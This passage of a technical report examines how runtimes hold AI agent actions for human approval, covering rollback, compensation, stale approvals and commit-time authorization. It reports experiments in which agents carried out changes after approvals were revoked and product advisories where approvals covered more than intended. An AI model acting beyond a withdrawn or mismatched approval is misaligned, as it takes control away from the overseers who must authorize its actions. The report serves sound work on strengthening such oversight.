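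| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

`git restore` and `git reset` left new, untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removed most of them, but it failed on the task where the bad step had changed a file's permissions.

Speed hardly matters here, since every method took a tiny fraction of a 30-minute hold. Cordon was slower than the Git methods, taking a median of 179 milliseconds for the bad step, rollback and check together, compared with 100 to 111. The useful result is that Cordon left nothing behind. But the test was small and involved no language model, so it does not show whether an agent would continue sensibly after a rollback.

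A second test did use a model, on 45 tasks that each included a rule violation. The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved, including the wait for approval. When Cordon rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because many runs ended early. That average leaves out the time an agent would need to finish the task another way.

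Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the tasks around violations that emerge over several steps, the kind Cordon checks for. On samples of ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

### Correcting the agent's context

After the runtime deletes the branch, the agent's conversation still contains results from it, which the agent may take as facts about production.

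Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They stopped an agent on 65 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, just after it had written to a database. They then varied whether the write was really in the database and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there, and together they completed these shares of the tasks:

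| Agent's history | Write is in the database | Write is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 49% | 28% |
| Reports failure | 38% | 45% |

The last column resembles the situation after a refusal. The models did much worse when the history reported a change that did not exist. For six of the eight models, the value of a success report clearly depended on whether the write was present. The failure message also stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference. A refusal notice should be equally explicit.

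The opposite mistake, recording a write as failed when it succeeded, can cause duplicates. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the history contained this mistake, compared with 4% when the history correctly recorded success. A runtime should therefore not report to the agent that it has undone everything while some effect remains.

In another experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. Adding a note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the models' accuracy on the next few entries from 51% to 66%. Most of this benefit came at the entry the note named. A note that flagged the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Rewriting the history to show the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%.

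These results suggest that a refusal notice needs more than "request refused". It should give the reviewer's reason, list everything the runtime discarded, and state the current facts, for example that the production table still has a single column for names.

Some of what the agent learned is still useful after a rollback. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, return both the environment and the conversation to an earlier point, then give the agent a short memory of the abandoned attempt. The memory contains the goal, facts about how the environment works, the routes the agent has tried and the reason the last attempt failed. It leaves out statements about the agent's current state, because the rollback may have made them false. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an undone action.

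In the running example, the agent could keep the finding that a payroll report reads the old column. It should drop the claim that a surname column exists. It can keep the successful test results only as a record of what happened on a deleted branch.

On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, agents using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 69.4% of tasks with rollback alone, 70.5% with the memory alone, and 76.8% with both. The agents were recovering from their own mistakes, so the results might differ when a reviewer refuses an action.

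Cutting the conversation back is safe only if the system also undoes the effects of the actions it removes from the record. If the agent has already sent a message, deleting the record of it would create the kind of mismatch between the conversation and the world that Pakhomov and colleagues found harmful.

### Compensating for effects already outside

An agent may act on an outside system before a refusal makes that action pointless. Suppose it books a refundable flight, then requests a hotel that costs more than the company normally allows. If the reviewer refuses the hotel and the trip falls through, the runtime has to compensate by asking the airline to cancel the flight, since deleting local files won't cancel it.

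Database researchers worked out a general method for this in 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which each commit separately. Each has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Other people can see each step as soon as it commits, so they may act on it before its compensation runs.

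*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. For each step, the system saves the inputs, the outputs and the reasons for the decision. It uses a dependency graph to identify which earlier steps it needs to compensate. It also stores the details needed to cancel a booking, such as the confirmation number and the cancellation deadline, separately from the conversation, because a model may lose track of them in a long one.

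Chang and Geng illustrate the problem with four planning puzzles, using models from early 2025. In one, a driver reached the airport by 12:40, and news of a traffic jam came at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had him leave for the airport at 1:05. An agent that forgets completed steps can't reliably undo them. The puzzles show how models fail but don't measure how often.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to undo an agent's completed actions. RAC logs every tool call and its result. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log, running the compensating action for each completed call, and adds a report to the agent's context. Developers can specify that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", or RAC can use a language model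 to identify the compensating action.

They tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, running each task three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
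| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is closest to a refusal, because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings when the third can't go ahead. With the stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed the task in all three runs. Three runs are too few for firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before using it. But their traces show one danger of letting a model replan after each failure. When they removed SagaLLM's limits in the second task, it ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

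RAC would need changes before it could handle refusals. After a refusal, it should skip the retries and the search for another tool. RAC also rolls back everything it can, including work unrelated to the failed call. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Its report could therefore omit an email that was sent, misleading the agent about which effects remain.

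Many actions have no good compensation, which is why compensation alone left most of the invalid emails in place in the Atomix tests. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover from and irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 49 restorable or compensable. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were stricter.

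Support for undoing agents' actions is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### When undoing erases someone else's work

Restoring an earlier state can erase other people's later changes, as it did in the SQLite trials. The same can happen with files. Suppose that during the hold the agent added a description of the new columns to a shared documentation page, and a colleague then corrected another paragraph. After the refusal, restoring the page from a saved copy would remove the colleague's correction along with the agent's text.

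Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four small text files. One was a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's edit from later ones. The result was the same for all four files.

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the colleague's edit | Erased the colleague's edit |
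| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file alone |

When the software leaves the file alone, the agent's edit stays too, and a person has to decide what to keep.

In one Git failure, the agent saved a version of a project and a colleague then saved another. The usual undo command steps back by one version, so it removed the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's. A check prevented this by refusing to undo unless the agent's version was still the latest. Even when no colleague had saved anything, undoing a version that completed a merge restored the files but not Git's record that the merge was in progress.

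To undo a database change, Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional update, which restores the old value only if the row still holds the value the agent wrote. It restored the row when a colleague had changed a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same row. These were small artificial cases in which the edits came one after another. In a busy system, someone could edit the row between the check and the restoration, so the runtime should perform both as a single database operation.

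## Is an approval still valid when the action finally runs?

Suppose the reviewer approves the layout change. The preview dates from minute 10 and the change runs at minute 40, so the approval may be based on facts that are 30 minutes old. Meanwhile, a customer may have entered a name that the agent's command can't split, or a colleague may have started a report that reads the old column.

### The gap between check and use

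Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in 66 agent tasks involving banking, messages, travel and office work, and found a possible case in 56. They cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 by combining the two calls into one operation. A runtime can't combine them when an action is held for approval, because the reviewer needs time between the two.

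While an action waits for approval, other agents can change the conditions that made it permissible. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. One agent asks to spend a credit and waits for a manager's approval. Meanwhile, a second agent spends a credit without needing approval. If the first agent's action still runs once the manager approves it, the team will have spent 11 credits, even though each request was within the limit when the system first checked it.

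An agent that keeps working can also invalidate its own request. Santos-Grueiro tested five models with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In one test case, each model requested two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both for version 7. The first change produced version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket. LangChain still made the second change for all five models.

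Ordinary access rules don't catch these errors. An agent can still have permission to use a tool after the decision about a particular case has gone out of date (*Runtime Control for AI Agents*, 2026).

### Four ways an approval can fail

| What went wrong | Example for the layout change | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The resource changed | A colleague renamed the column | Compare the table with what the reviewer saw |
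| Someone withdrew the approval | The reviewer noticed a problem at minute 38 | Ask the approval service whether the approval still stands |
| The request changed | The command now also deletes the old column | Compare the command with the approved one |
| A required earlier step did not finish | The backup failed | Confirm that the backup is complete |

Any one of these checks can fail while the other three pass. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system in which one session queued a file edit for approval while another session got approval for a newer version and saved it. Nobody had withdrawn the first approval, and the user, file and operation all matched, so the system ran the old edit and overwrote the newer work. This happened in one live run. In a separate test, comparing the file's revision number before each write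 blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

The runtime has to look up the permission again before each action, because a revision number does not change when an approval is withdrawn. If a manager withdraws permission to release a program, the program's files stay the same, so a check of the files still passes. *Nexus* (2026), which runs agents across several devices, repeats the permission lookup before each action. When testers revoked permission during six runs, each run finished the read that was already queued but stopped before it created a write command.

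### Commit-time authorization

In July 2026 Santos-Grueiro proposed commit-time authorization, which combines these checks. At the moment an action takes effect, the system must have a complete justification for it that meets five conditions:

- **Grant:** an approval is still in force and names this exact action.
- **Premises:** the facts the approval relied on still hold.
- **Dependencies:** any required earlier steps have finished.
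- **Binding:** the target, operation and contents of the request match those in the approval.
- **Eligibility:** the route by which the request arrived is still allowed. For example, nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced it.

The same justification has to meet all five. In symbols, with J for a justification and s for a condition, the rule is

∃J ∀s: J meets s

A weaker rule, ∀s ∃J, requires only that each condition be met by some justification. A ticket example shows how this rule goes wrong. An owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it.

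| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version | No | Yes |

The weaker rule combines the live grant from approval 3 with the current version from approval 4 and allows the change. Both facts are true, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. Commit-time authorization prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to. An approval could also simply name the version it covers. Santos-Grueiro found this mix-up only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice.

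A program called CommitGate selects a complete justification, and the service that makes the change confirms that justification in the same indivisible operation as the write. Otherwise, an owner could revoke the approval between the check and the write.

If one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, the approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action, and the ticket service uses it up as it writes. Revoking the approval does not cancel a permit already issued, so the permit should expire quickly and the runtime should wait until the hold ends to request it. In cloud tests with 16 workers acting on separate targets, at least 99.69% of actions finished before a 300-millisecond permit expired. EffectMatch, described earlier, also makes each approval single-use and voids it if the target or its state changes.

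### Failures in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all for faults that the makers have fixed. Thirteen concern the agent OpenClaw, two concern Cursor, and two concern Claude Code.

In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, though nothing had changed since the approval. One product let a standing approval for an exact command cover the same program with different arguments. Another showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed. For example, a product would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents. In the case closest to a held action, a queued operation went ahead after the operator had tightened the rules.

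The advisories were narrowly selected and most concern one product, so they can't show how common such faults are. But shorter holds would not have prevented the 12 mismatches. Preventing them requires an exact comparison between the request and the approval.

Some widely used toolkits lack these checks. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the resource. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which guards against a changed request.

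### What agents do when an approval disappears

In Santos-Grueiro's coding test, OpenHands agents fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code and published it. After the agents read a valid approval for production, the release service silently revoked it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted the task four times with each of two versions of the service.

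One version of the service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, and it accepted all 12 production releases even though their approval had been revoked. The protected version also checked the approval as part of the write, and it accepted none in its 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a staging site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions suggested, and in the other it stopped. When no approval was revoked, the protected version accepted all 12 releases.

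The result for the unprotected service follows from its design, since it never checked the approval. The experiment is useful because the agents' code passed its tests every time, including in the unauthorized releases, so a team that judged the agents by whether their code worked would have missed the problem.

A second study measured whether it helps to tell the agent that an approval or its conditions have changed. The agents carried out 18 tasks on small online services and were instructed to make changes only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorized change.

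| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen sent the change before the notice could arrive.

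Without a signal, the agent often had no way to know about the change. But its ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, while Sonnet completed 9. The status tool helped GPT because GPT checked the status in 34 of 36 runs. The other models checked it in at most half of theirs.

A runtime should therefore notify the agent when something relevant changes during a hold, so that the agent can revise or withdraw its request. The notice can't replace the final check. In another LangChain test, the owner made a change between the agent's request and the approval, so the model had no turn to react. LangChain carried out all 28 unauthorized writes, and the protected version refused all 28.

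### Which changes matter?

Most changes during a hold are unrelated to the held action. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. The paper's program, ATR, stores the conditions that justify the refund and rechecks any that a change affects.

| Change during the wait | ATR's response |
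|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the request |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the request |
| Someone corrects the record to say the product was not defective | Asks the agent to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Blocks the refund |

All five changes alter a version number, so a rule that rejects any new version would stop the refund every time. In tests built from 15 such changes, that rule rejected all 84,000 requests that were still valid. ATR kept them all and released no invalid ones. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows only that ATR applies those conditions correctly.

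ATR can wrongly allow an action when nobody recorded a relevant condition or link. When Lyu and colleagues removed the only link between a critical fact and the action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed about the same percentage of unsafe cases. The facts an approval depends on can also be stored in different systems. In one test, the refund policy changed in another system just after the check. A write that confirmed only the order's version went through all 100 times, while one that also confirmed the policy's version never did.

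### ShiftGuard

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test that measures both kinds of error. It covers 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and pairs harmless changes with harmful ones. In one pair, an agent asks to promote a validated data snapshot. The snapshot then gets a new version number, either from an audit update that leaves it valid or from a failed validation that makes promotion unsafe.

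They ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database and made each change at the worst moment, just before the write. They compared three checks:

| Check at the write | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes under listed conditions | Unlisted hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The target's version is the same | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The listed safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

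The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The last column matters most for approvals. One of the five unlisted hazards was an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The condition check missed this because nobody had listed expiry as a condition. The version check caught it because the expiry was stored in the same row. Every check missed two hazards because they changed other tables. In one, a new job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.

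Adding the missing condition did not fully solve that problem. If the new job was still registering its use of the file when the deletion began, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. These deletions stopped only after the researchers made both operations take the same lock.

Version checks also depend on where the version number comes from. No unsafe write got through when the runtime used the version it had recorded when the agent read the record. With the version in the model's request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because models sometimes gave the wrong number and a harmful change could then advance the record to that number.

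The information in a refusal affected what the models did next. They tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. Showing them current data instead reduced this to 26.6%, and also naming the failed condition reduced it to 1.6%. The four models tested were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and stronger models may need less explanation.

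### How long does an approval stay valid?

A runtime can also put an expiry time on each approval. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, August 2026) examined how quickly verdicts go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. The researchers judged each proposed action again eight simulation steps later. The verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the slowest-changing system and 48.4% in the fastest, including refusals that would have become approvals. Of the actions that were acceptable at first, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable when they ran.

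A shorter wait would not always have helped. In two of the systems, nearly half the verdicts had changed after one step, and the share barely rose after that.

Shraga and colleagues therefore estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

δ = min(δ_max, m / v)

Here m is the distance between the current value and the limit, v is a running average of the value's recent change per step, and δ_max is a fixed maximum. Suppose the layout change needs 40 GB of free disk space, the server has 70 GB, and the free space has been changing by about 1.5 GB a minute. The margin is 30 GB, so the approval lasts 20 minutes. The 20 minutes start when someone measures the disk space, not when the reviewer clicks "approve". If the measurement was taken at minute 10, the approval would expire at minute 30, and the runtime would have to measure again before running the change at minute 40.

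This rule cut expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. It did not lower performance in the sensor network, the one system where the researchers compared effects on performance. A fixed deadline for all approvals made performance clearly worse.

The formula gives only an estimate, because a sudden jump can use up the margin at once. It also works only for a quantity that moves gradually towards a limit. A reviewer can change their mind without warning, so the runtime has to check for withdrawn approvals directly. The simulations contained no human reviewers, and their steps do not correspond to a fixed number of minutes, so the percentages do not apply to a 30-minute hold.

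### Tying an approval to its evidence

To judge whether an approval is still valid, the runtime needs a record of what the reviewer approved and on what grounds. A log entry such as "Alice approved" contains neither. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each decision in an append-only ledger. Each entry includes a snapshot of the evidence shown to the reviewer, the version of the company's policy, and a hash of the exact item approved, such as a code change.

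A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the final action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took included the required approval.
2. The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start of the transaction.
3. The item about to take effect has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may run.
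4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, the policy allows that use.

The system reuses an earlier approval only if the policy version has not changed, the new case matches the old one under a strict comparison, and the reviewer's credentials are still valid. It then writes a new entry for the new case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on records of past human decisions. Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews of agents' code, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of decisions on writing suggestions. But about 38% of the reused decisions on writing suggestions differed from the person's actual decision. Matching text was not enough to predict a person's choice for these suggestions, so reuse suits actions with firm criteria better than matters of taste. The researchers did not run the design in a live system, and the records contained no real credentials.

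The design proves what the reviewer saw, but none of the four conditions checks whether that evidence is still true. The adapter could also apply a rule that the company replaced during the hold, because the policy version is fixed at the start. A long hold therefore needs an added check. The runtime could recheck the facts in the stored snapshot and confirm that the policy version is still in force.

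### Rejecting too much or too little

Every needless rejection can lead to another hold. Suppose the runtime rejects an approval after any change to the table, and q is the probability that a harmless change arrives during a hold. If the holds are independent, the action needs 1/(1 − q) holds on average. At q = 0.5 that is two holds, or an hour of waiting. In the running example q is close to 1, because customers add records all the time, so the layout change might never run. Repeated requests also wear reviewers down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) weighs this danger against the danger of leaving old permissions in force. Atomix aborts a transaction whose data has changed, so it has the same drawback on a busy table.

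The runtime can sometimes prevent the change instead of reacting to it. Peng and Wu's system can reserve the credit that a pending request would spend. In their tests, one request waited one second for approval while a competitor tried to use the same budget. When the system only rechecked at the end, the competitor always spent the budget first and every pending approval was lost. With reservations, none were lost, and 16 unrelated transfers finished during the wait. The test guaranteed a competitor, so real losses would be lower. Reservations suit budgets, seats and stock, although a 30-minute hold prevents others from using the reserved amount for that long.

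For the layout change, the runtime can use strict comparisons for the command text, the table's existing columns and the policy version, which should not change during the hold. For the customer records, it can instead check that the approved method can split every name now in the table. It should run these checks, confirm the backup and the approval, and make the change in one database transaction. If a single new name fails, the reviewer can review only that name instead of the whole change.

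All of these checks would still miss a colleague's new report that reads the old column unless someone had listed it. Keeping the old column until its removal is approved separately, at a later date, gives the team time to find the report.
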